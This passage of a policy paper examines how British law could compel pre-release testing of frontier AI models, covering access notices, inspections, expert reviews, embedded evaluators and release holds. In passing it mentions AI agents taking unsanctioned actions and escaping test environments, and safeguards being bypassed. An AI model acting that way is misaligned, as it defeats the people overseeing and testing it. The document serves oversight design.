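| Security | An isolated test network, a list of approved testers and prompt reports of any incident |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's files. If anyone alters the files, the code changes, so officials can later check whether D released the version they tested.

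Most tests need only a remote connection. Testers need access to the weights, the model's internal parameters, if they want to retrain the model to see how easily someone who stole a copy could remove its safeguards. They can do this on D's servers without taking a copy away.

Access to the model's reasoning matters because a tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model was unable to produce a working attack or chose not to. Developers often hide the full reasoning from customers, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models.

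### How close existing British powers come

Under section 100(3) of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can make a company show it a test remotely and in real time, usually by sharing a screen on a video call. The company's employees run the test while Ofcom watches, and Ofcom accepts in its guidance that it cannot control the service or alter the test set-up.

This may be enough for a social media algorithm, because Ofcom can supply a set of test posts and see how many the algorithm catches. Frontier model testing is less predictable, because someone trying to get round a safeguard reads each answer before choosing the next question. Doing this through D's employees on a video call would be very slow, and D would see the questions and could train the model to handle them. Ofcom usually wants results as totals or averages, whereas an AI tester needs a full record of what the model did.

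Section 100(3) still has two features worth copying. Ofcom must give the company at least seven days' notice, which is short enough for a 30-day release schedule. Ofcom can also use the power on a regulated company with no premises in Britain. Its separate powers to watch a test during an audit or inspection work only through equipment on British premises.

The CMA's power to order a test under section 69(5) of the DMCC Act can extend to field trials of an algorithm, according to its *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*. Before ordering a test, the CMA considers how useful the evidence would be, whether the company can realistically run the test, and whether the cost is proportionate. The CMA can send staff to supervise only if it has designated the company or is investigating it for a breach, and only after the company has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an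 outside expert. A testing body with 30 days would not have time to wait for D to break one notice before sending another.

The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, can send an assessment notice under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018). Its staff can then enter premises, inspect equipment, demand explanations and watch the company process personal data. This power can reach AI companies. The ICO (2026), as the regulator was then called, listed assessment notices among its powers when it announced an investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok. But the regulator can use these notices only to check compliance with data protection law, which has little to do with whether a model can plan a cyber attack.

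The closest existing power is in telecoms law. Under section 105N of the Communications Act 2003 (*Power of OFCOM to assess compliance with security duties*), Ofcom can assess a network's security or arrange for someone else to do so, and the network company must cooperate and pay the reasonable costs. Section 105O (*Power of OFCOM to give assessment notices*) lets Ofcom order the company to have another person carry out specified tests, including tests that might damage the network, provided they use techniques a real attacker might use. Requiring a developer to let AISI attack a model's safeguards would be a fairly small extension of these powers, but Parliament would also have to create the safety duties for the tests to check.

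Under both kinds of assessment notice, the company does not normally have to comply until the time for an appeal has passed or, if it appeals, until the appeal is decided. This delay would ruin a test before release. If companies had four weeks to appeal, D could do nothing until day 28 and release the model two days later. The Information Commission can shorten the wait to seven days if it explains why the matter is urgent, or to less if it also has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence. Ofcom's *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003* describes an urgent procedure for telecoms as well. Almost every test before release would be urgent, so a testing statute should make the fast procedure the normal one.

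### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and lets officials test a model themselves. The power belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The official text on the Commission's *Article 92* page lets the Office evaluate a model if the information it has already requested is insufficient to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

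Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the second ground as depending on an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. But the Act mentions an alert only as a particular example, so the Office can probably act on this ground without one.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the technical detail and is the best available template for a British access notice. The European Commission must specify the form, conditions and deadline for access, and can set minimum speeds and capacity. It can ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

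*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power took effect on 2 August 2026, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For D, 3% of turnover would be £600 million.

By early December, the European Commission had shown no public sign of using its power to require access to a model. Its first formal requests to developers, on 24 August, were for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 that same week, but Brussels had negotiated for the access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity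 agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The wait was three months, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

The European Commission is still working out how to carry out the most intrusive testing. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. On 27 November the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Its questions included how long these evaluators should stay, which internal models they should see, and when a developer could redact their findings. The EU rules are useful as a drafting model, but nobody yet knows how a developer will respond to a compulsory request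 or how long the tests will take.

### Developer D's 30 days

D receives an access notice and an information notice together on day 0. Both follow a standard form, so there is no draft stage. D has seven days to provide access, which is also the minimum period Ofcom must give for remote viewing.

Engineers on both sides spend the first week setting up the connection and isolating the test network. On day 4, the testers receive D's own test scores and incident logs under the information notice, which they use to help them decide where to start. If the logs show that the model once left a test environment, the testers may look first at what it does when unsupervised.

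Access opens on day 7. The testers spend two days repeating some of D's tests to check the connection, then run their main tests from day 9 to day 18. At 100 agent runs a day, they could complete 1,000, but at the average rate of AISI's cyber tests in July, about 30 a day, they would complete only about 300. D's full test records arrive on day 10, and the testers can then look for dangers that D tested for briefly and then dropped.

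They spend days 19 to 22 reading the results and repeating any that look surprising. D gets a draft report on day 23 and has three days to point out mistakes, such as a tool that was not working. The final report is ready on day 27, three days before release.

This schedule has almost no slack. If D opened access on day 14 instead of day 7, the report would be ready on day 34, four days after the launch, which the notice alone could not delay.

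### When the model changes after testing

The developer will probably keep working on the model during the tests. Often it should, so that it can fix any flaws the testers find in the safeguards. A rule that froze the model on day 7 would prevent those fixes. But if there were no rule on changes, the developer could submit a fairly harmless version, retrain it a week later and release a much more capable model with a reassuring official report based on the earlier version.

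A statute could instead require D to report every change and list which changes count as material. After a material change, D could not rely on the earlier results until the testing body had reviewed the model again. The list would include any further training, new tools such as web browsing, more time for the model to reason, and the removal of a safeguard. An extra filter on dangerous answers would not normally count, because it does not change the underlying model.

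Parliament could also define a material change by its effect. The European Commission, for example, can reopen a closed case after a "significant change to the systemic risks" of a model. This definition fits the purpose better than a list of changes, but D would have to judge the effect of its own changes as a launch date approached. A list is easier to enforce, because the fingerprint would show whether the files had changed and the testing body could demand the model's version history, as the CMA can for an algorithm's code.

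The testing body would not have to start again after each change. Ofcom's guidance already allows for repeating a test to see whether a company's repair has worked. But a very short retest can miss a real change in the model. Suppose the original model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts and the retrained one in 20%. With 100 attempts on each model, testers would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 20 attempts on each, they would usually miss it. A material change on day 27 might therefore leave too little time for a useful retest.

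### Models used only inside the company

A notice that applies "before release" does not work if the developer never releases the model. A developer may keep its most capable model for its own research, where few outsiders know what it can do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes this finding and argues that the EU AI Act may cover models like this. A British statute should be explicit about whether it covers them. It could, for example, let the testing body send a notice once a developer starts using a new frontier model for its own work.

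Deciding which internal models Britain can reach is harder. If D uses the model only in California, Parliament has no British sale to attach a condition to. Parliament could instead place the duty on the company, requiring any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to give access to the stronger models it keeps for itself. Britain would be demanding a lot in return for access to one national market, and D might decide to stop selling there. The US government would probably object too. It had already delayed British access to some advanced models by July 2026, according to Liam Byrne's remarks in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

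A narrower rule would cover internal models that D uses in Britain, and any others involved in a serious incident affecting Britain. This is more realistic, but a model that D uses only in California would not be tested until such an incident had already caused harm.

### A weaker interface than the developer's own

D could also give access on time but through an interface that makes the model look less capable than it is. D might give the model less time to reason, switch off some tools, or supply a compressed copy that needs less computing power. Some of these limits could be innocent, because D's ordinary customer interface may have them too.

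The EU regulation lets the Commission ask for the same access as the developer's employees have. A British notice could require D to give testers at least the access that its own safety evaluators had. The testers could check this in the first two days by repeating a sample of D's tests. If D's records showed success in 60% of attempts and the testers managed 35% with the same instructions, D's engineers would have to find out why. The testers can make this comparison only if D has already handed over its results, which is a good reason to set an earlier deadline for the information notice.

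Giving officials the same access as D's evaluators is not always enough. If those evaluators never had a copy of the model with reduced safeguards, officials would not get one either. The notice should therefore also set minimum terms of access.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and official competence

Testing a model over a remote connection gives away less than developers worried about trade secrets might fear. It mainly shows how the model behaves, much of which the developer is about to sell to the public anyway. The source code, the weights and the model's full reasoning are more sensitive. Testers could begin with the least revealing form of access that would answer their question, and explain in writing why they need anything more.

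Outside experts need tighter rules because they may also work for D's competitors. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. A British statute should copy both rules.

Theft of the weights would be worse than the leak of a document, because the thief could run the model without D's safeguards and nobody could take the copy back. The simplest protection is to keep the weights on D's servers, but doing so does not address the danger in AISI's July tests, which came from the agents' actions. The testing body should therefore have to meet a security standard before it can send any access notices, and should have to tell D promptly if something goes wrong.

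The EU rule on logging makes this harder. If D keeps logs, it can read the test questions and train its model on them. If nobody keeps logs, investigators will struggle to work out how an agent escaped or whether an intruder got in. The testing body could keep the logs itself and show D the relevant parts after an incident.

AISI found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, so it is hard to argue that its officials lack the skill to test frontier models. The objection is stronger for a new regulator, or for AISI if several developers released models in the same month. The EU has also had to build this expertise. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external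 evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Poor official tests could be worse than none, because D could cite a clean result to reassure its customers.

Even skilled testers have to decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Martino Lena notes that developers currently make these choices themselves and do not have to disclose them, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible. A British testing body would need to publish its own criteria before the first notice, or it could end up using a developer's own standards to judge its model.

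## Inspectors, entry to premises and expert reviews

Information notices and access notices rely on the developer to hand over the right material. If a testing body suspects that a company is hiding an incident or deleting records, it may want to send someone to look. British regulators can enter the premises themselves or order a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but either could withdraw its consent.

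### Safety inspectors' powers

Section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives safety inspectors some of the broadest powers of entry in British law. They can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any hour if the situation may be dangerous, without court approval or notice to the company. They can bring experts and equipment, and a police officer if they expect serious obstruction.

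Once inside, an inspector can order people not to disturb the premises or anything in them for as long as is reasonably necessary for the investigation. If an object looks dangerous, the inspector can have it dismantled or tested, and can take it away to examine it, prevent tampering or keep it as evidence. Before a test, the inspector must consult suitable people about the dangers of the test. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in July, so it would be sensible to put model testers under the same duty.

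Anyone likely to have relevant information must answer the inspector's questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. They can choose one person to sit with them. Nobody can use the answers as evidence against them, or against their spouse or civil partner, in any proceedings. This protects witnesses better than the DMCC Act, which lets prosecutors use some compelled statements. The protection would suit an inquiry into an escaped AI agent, where the engineer who made the mistake may be best able to explain it.

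Section 25 lets an inspector seize an object or substance found on the premises and make it harmless, if necessary by destroying it, if the inspector reasonably believes that it is an imminent danger of serious personal injury. The inspector must then write a report on the circumstances and give a copy to someone responsible at the premises. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) lists section 25 among its inspectors' powers.

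Both sections were written for physical things in buildings. A laptop is an "article" under the Act, but a set of model weights probably isn't, and seizing one copy would leave the others running. "Imminent" is also a high bar, and a model that could help someone build a weapon over several months would not meet it. An agent already interfering with hospital equipment might, but the quickest remedy would be to order whoever controls the servers to shut it down, which is closer to a prohibition notice than a seizure.

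The power to order that things be left undisturbed would transfer better. Companies often delete logs automatically after a set period, and developers often replace model versions. With this power, a testing body could order a developer to keep the logs and the model version involved in an incident, even before officials knew what to ask for.

### What inspectors would find in Developer D's London office

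Suppose Developer D has engineers and laptops in London but keeps its weights and logs in American data centres. A safety inspector could question the engineers and examine the laptops, which might contain messages, draft reports and some test results. The inspector could also require a person to help with matters "within that person's control". An engineer who can log in to the American servers arguably has some control over the logs, and so might be required to open them. D would reply that a British inspector's powers stop at the border. The wording of the 1974 Act does not settle the point.

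Schedule 12 of the OSA, *OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit*, lets Ofcom enter business premises without a warrant if it gives at least seven days' notice, although Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* describes entry as a step for exceptional cases. Ofcom can also send an audit notice, which requires a company to let Ofcom check whether it is complying with its duties or how likely it is to breach them. If Ofcom needs to search without warning, it can ask a court for a warrant. Its staff must search at a reasonable hour unless that would defeat the purpose of the search.

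A week's notice helps with a technical audit because D can make sure the right engineers are there. It also gives D's staff time to delete damaging messages, so a testing body that suspected concealment would need the warrant.

The CMA has more experience with unannounced inspections. Its officers carry them out in cartel investigations, and the DMCC Act gives it similar powers over designated technology firms that it suspects of breaking the rules that apply to them. Officers can demand relevant electronic information accessible from the premises, even if the server is elsewhere. This power is the best fit for D's London office, because if an engineer there can open the incident logs, the officers can require a copy.

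The CMA's approach works less well for weights. D should allow very few employees to copy them, and an official who downloaded them to a machine in London would create a new opportunity to steal them. D could also stop its London staff from opening the logs, perhaps for ordinary security reasons, or cut off their accounts when inspectors reached reception. Leaked files published in 2022 showed that Uber had cut off access during raids on several of its offices. A testing statute could treat a deliberate cut-off as obstruction, which is already an offence under the OSA. Serving an information notice on the whole company at the same time as the inspection would be safer still, since D would have to answer it whoever was logged in.

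Nuclear inspectors have a more lasting presence. Operating a nuclear power station in Britain requires a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assigns inspectors to licensed sites, which they visit regularly. They get to know the plant and its managers, and staff know whom to approach with a worry. An inspector who visited D's London office every month might learn that D had dropped a planned test or that two teams disagreed about a result, which documents might not show.

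A nuclear inspector can visit the reactor itself, but D's London office has nothing equivalent to inspect. D does its most important work in California, where Parliament cannot give anyone a right of entry. Britain could require D to host a British inspector there as a condition of selling the model in the UK, but this would need D's cooperation and probably the US government's. Any inspectors created under the AI agent clause would face the same problem.

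Entry powers would also affect developers unevenly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would be heavily exposed, while a competitor with only a small sales office in the UK would have little to inspect. A company could reduce its exposure by moving researchers out of Britain, which ministers want to avoid. This is a good reason to reserve searches for suspected concealment and serious incidents, and to use notices for routine work.

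### Skilled person reviews

In a skilled person review, a regulator orders a report by an outside expert, and the firm under review pays for it. Under section 166 of FSMA, the financial regulators can appoint the expert themselves or make the firm appoint someone they have nominated or approved. The expert is usually an accountancy, consulting or law firm.

The regulator sets the questions and receives the report. The firm's contract with the expert must allow the expert to cooperate with the regulator and pass on relevant findings, so the firm cannot use client confidentiality to keep unfavourable ones private. The firm's staff and contractors must help the expert.

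The financial regulators order dozens of these reviews in a typical year. A narrow one may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a large one several million. A £2 million review would cost D 0.01% of its annual turnover.

The CMA and Ofcom have copied the idea. The CMA can order reports on firms it has designated or is considering for designation. Ofcom can order a report when it suspects that a service has breached its duties or wants to understand the risk of a breach. It must also obtain one before it can require a service to use particular technology to find terrorist or child sexual abuse content. Parliament could use the same safeguard for frontier models by making the testing body get an independent expert's opinion before using its most intrusive powers.

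A review often takes months, so it would be little help with a model due for release in 30 days. It would be more useful for examining things that change slowly, such as how well D protects its weights, how it decides that a model is safe, and whether a manager can overrule the safety team. A review that began in January and ended in May would come too late for one or two releases but could improve the testing of all later ones.

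An expert review would also work better than a search if D's logs or staff are abroad. An expert whom D has to assist can ask for the logs wherever D keeps them, and can interview engineers in California by video. If D refused, the testing body would still have the problem of enforcing a British penalty abroad.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers already admit outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace.

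According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic compared independent researchers who have employee-level access to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

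METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn by working within a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Neither testing a finished model nor searching a London office could have produced this estimate.

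However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Byrne raised these redactions with the Prime Minister. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. Its reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but readers cannot judge that for themselves.

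OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. A team of six will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, according to Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

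Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant their requests for further access, and can request redactions. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face break-in involved an internal-only model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no regulator has a right to see them.

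A skilled person would send the full report to the regulator, but the public would usually see none of it, because reviews of banks are normally confidential. METR and Transluce can at least publish something and explain what they had to leave out. A testing statute could give the testing body the full report and require a public version with the redactions marked.

The comparison with bank examiners fails because a bank cannot send its examiners away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This is legally correct, and it matters most when an evaluator finds something damaging.

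Voluntary access has advantages. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, whereas a company under a legal order might tell employees to speak only with a lawyer present. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for not providing the employee-like access its chief executive promised, but he welcomes the pilot because the company agreed to it voluntarily. Under a statute, the testing body could leave these arrangements in place while they worked, and order a skilled person review if a developer withdrew access or redacted too much.

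### When the inspected firm pays

In a skilled person review, the firm pays the expert, but the regulator controls the choice of expert and the questions, which reduces the conflict of interest. Some conflict remains, because a consultancy that reviews a bank this year may hope to sell it ordinary advice next year, and so may soften its criticism. It may also let the review grow, since the bank cannot refuse to pay. The regulator therefore has to check the expert's other contracts and keep the work within its original scope.

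Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture has fewer safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September and pays it directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither was available yet.

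Refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent either. METR took no payment from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both need access to do their work, and the companies decide whether to invite them back. Gyges adds that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and thinks a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to stand aside. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

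Ofcom and the UK's financial regulators already charge fees to the industries they oversee. A testing body could similarly charge every frontier developer an annual fee and pay its chosen experts from the common fund, so that a developer could not reward a gentle reviewer or withhold payment from a harsh one. The law would have to make the fee compulsory. With only a handful of developers contributing, each would still provide a large share of the money.

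Finding enough experts would be harder. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That restriction is reasonable for an individual who has just read a competitor's training plans, but if it applied to whole organisations, it could leave a British testing body with almost nobody qualified to appoint.

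## Powers to delay a release until testing is done

Officials can learn from documents, tests and inspections that a model is dangerous, but the developer can still release it before they finish their report. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI concluded that a model might seriously help users develop weapons of mass destruction. In his answer, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Narayan restated the government's preference for regulating AI "at the point of use", which is too late to delay or prohibit a release.

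Parliament could choose between four designs. It could require the developer to notify the testing body but not to wait before release. It could impose a standstill, a fixed period after notification during which a release is unlawful. It could let officials order a hold in individual cases. Or it could require pre-clearance, which makes a release unlawful until the authority approves it. British law already uses all four in other fields, and they differ most in what happens when officials do not finish in time.

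### Notification with no duty to wait

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how the police and intelligence agencies obtain private communications. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added section 258A, which has been in force since 20 June 2025. It lets a minister order a telecoms or postal company to give notice "a reasonable time" before any technical change that would make it harder for the authorities to get messages or records they can lawfully demand. If the company does not give notice, the minister can ask a court for an injunction.

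According to the government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024), section 258A gives ministers no power to stop a change, and the company can go ahead without their consent. Officials contact the company within 10 working days if they need more information. A minister who wants to intervene has to use a different power.

Two features of this scheme would suit AI. The government consults each company and agrees a list of the services and changes that matter, so officials don't receive many trivial notifications. It also does not intend the duty to cover security patches, and D should similarly be able to repair a broken safeguard at once. The secrecy rule would suit AI less well. It prevents a company from revealing that it has received a section 258A notice, but the public has a reasonable interest in knowing which models officials have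 had a chance to test.

### The short wait for mergers

Technology companies that the CMA has designated must report certain share purchases worth £25 million or more before completing them, under section 57 of the DMCC Act. The CMA has five working days to decide whether the report is complete. If it accepts the report, the company must wait another five working days, although the CMA can let the deal through sooner. Inside Global Tech's *Overview of the UK's New Digital Markets Regime* (2024) explains that the process restarts if the CMA rejects a report, but that the CMA cannot reject a complete one to gain time.

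The whole process can take as little as two weeks. The CMA uses the time only to decide whether to open a merger investigation. When the wait ends, the company can complete the deal even if the CMA has not decided. A company that completes too early risks a penalty of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Gowling WLG's *UK merger control*. For D, the maximum would be £2 billion. The CMA or an injured third party can also take the company to court.

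This design gives companies certainty and officials a strong reason to work quickly. But five days, though enough time to read a report on a share purchase, is far too short to test a frontier model.

### Holds in individual cases

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can make an initial enforcement order, which stops two merging companies from combining their businesses while it investigates. The CMA needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a merger is under way or planned, and does not have to show that the merger would do any harm. Most orders apply to deals that have already completed and require the buyer to run its new business separately.

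An order has no fixed end date and normally lasts until the CMA clears the merger or deals with its concerns another way. The CMA made one in June 2020 after Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, and did not reach its first final decision until November 2021.

A testing body would need a similarly low threshold. Officials should be able to order a hold if they reasonably suspect a dangerous capability and cannot finish testing before the launch. If they had to prove first that the model was dangerous, they would need the results they wanted more time to obtain. A hold should expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it and give reasons, because an open-ended hold would be too harsh. Facebook and Giphy could both keep trading during the investigation, but D would earn nothing from a model it could not sell.

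Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, a company that asks for a review of an order to build or keep an interception capability must not make relevant changes to the affected services during the review. It does not have to comply with the order during that time. Parliament could copy this rule for AI by requiring D to hold back its model while an urgent court challenge was under way.

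### Approval before release

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers that threaten national security. Anyone buying a large stake in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, which include parts of the AI industry, must notify the government and wait for approval. The government has 30 working days from accepting the notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment can take another 75 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees.

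The Act sets ministers a deadline, but a deal is not automatically approved if they miss it. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, it is void, meaning it has no legal effect. An investor might therefore need a minister's approval to buy a large stake in a British AI laboratory, while the laboratory needs nobody's approval to release a model. Parliament could not use the same sanction for model releases, because a court can treat a share sale as if it never happened but cannot undo the release of a model that people have already used or downloaded.

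Under the stricter rule for medicines, a company cannot sell a new drug in Britain without a marketing authorisation. The medicines regulator normally has 210 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If the regulator is late, the drug stays off the market. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested a comparable licensing system for AI in spring 2026 but met resistance from the industry and from colleagues.

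One important weakness in the comparison with medicines is that a general-purpose model has no defined use. A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular disease at a particular dose, and the regulator can weigh trial results against known side effects. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds among the ten gaps it identifies. Without those definitions, a testing body would have no agreed standard for granting approval.

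Nuclear regulators break approval into stages. At a hold point, the operator must stop until the Office for Nuclear Regulation consents to the next step, such as restarting a reactor after a long inspection. There is no general deadline for that decision. For a frontier model, the stages might be use by the developer's own staff, access for a few hundred outside customers, and release to the public. Officials could learn something at each stage, and D could begin to earn money before the public release. But a nuclear operator plans a restart months ahead with inspectors who already know the plant, while AISI would often be seeing a model for the first time.

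### The American 30-day framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a notification scheme that looks voluntary on paper. A developer can give the US government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

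The executive order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. That release may come well before the public launch, so an ordinary customer could wait longer than 30 days. Lawyers often summarise the period as a review before public release, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues do in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

The length was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The LessWrong commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* welcomed the change, noting that 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle". It also predicted that every leading laboratory would take part whether or not it wanted to. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the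 US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, offline. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that this was three days after Fable 5's launch and that the government cited a claimed way to bypass the model's safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

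Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system unless an existing or new law authorised it, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. So far the administration has not needed a formal permit system. It used export control law against Anthropic, and OpenAI then agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, and FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank closer to the right, both call the result licensing in practice. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a gradual launch, but after the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier it could hardly treat the request as optional.

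US officials completed the framework over the summer and have kept it secret. In October they refused a freedom of information request for 30 records, despite having reached an agreement with the requester in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of the withheld records, as described by Bot Mutiny, includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September. The messages name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials have therefore been approving early users regularly, and they began before the framework was finished. The index does not show how long reviews take or whether a developer can launch if officials miss the deadline.

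The rules are unclear to developers and allies. In September, the White House asked companies not to share models with AISI, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. A British statute should also publish a threshold while keeping the tests classified.

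### Developer D when testing takes 45 days

Suppose D notifies the testing body on day 0, gives it access to the model, and plans to launch on day 30. The testers find they need 45 days. The table assumes a 30-day standstill and a hold of up to 21 days.

| Design | What happens on day 30 | What the testers' report can change |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | D launches | The report arrives 15 days after the launch |
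| Standstill | The period ends and D launches | The report arrives 15 days after the launch |
| Hold in individual cases | D waits if early results justify an order, and otherwise launches | If D waits, the report arrives six days before the hold expires |
| Pre-clearance | D waits | The authority can approve or refuse on day 45 at the earliest |

A 30-day standstill would only stop D from bringing the launch forward, because D already planned to wait 30 days. A standstill of 30 working days, the period in the investment Act, would end on about day 42, three days before the tests finish. A 60-day standstill would cover the tests but delay the release for 15 days after a good result, unless officials could end it early, as the CMA can for mergers.

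D could also avoid any delay by notifying 15 days sooner. Large companies plan launches well ahead, and a standstill would reward those that involved the testers early. But a model may still be in training 45 days before its launch, so the statute would have to specify whether a material change restarted the standstill.

Under pre-clearance, D bears all the risk of slow testing. If two other developers submitted models in the same week and AISI needed 80 days instead of 45, D would lose 50 days. A hold puts more of the risk on officials, who must impose it by day 30 or lose the chance. The hold works only if the testers have learned something by then.

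### The argument for a standstill

The case for making every frontier developer wait depends on six premises.

1. Some frontier models can help people do serious harm within days of release.
2. Testers can find a useful share of the dangers before the standstill ends.
3. Preventing the harm is much easier before release than after.
4. Some developers will not wait for the results unless the law makes them.
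5. Someone will act on a bad result.
6. Waiting in Britain prevents more harm than it causes.

Hacking provides the best evidence for the premise that a model could cause harm soon after its release. CEPS reports that AISI found Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. A criminal could use such a model on the day of its release, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and time.

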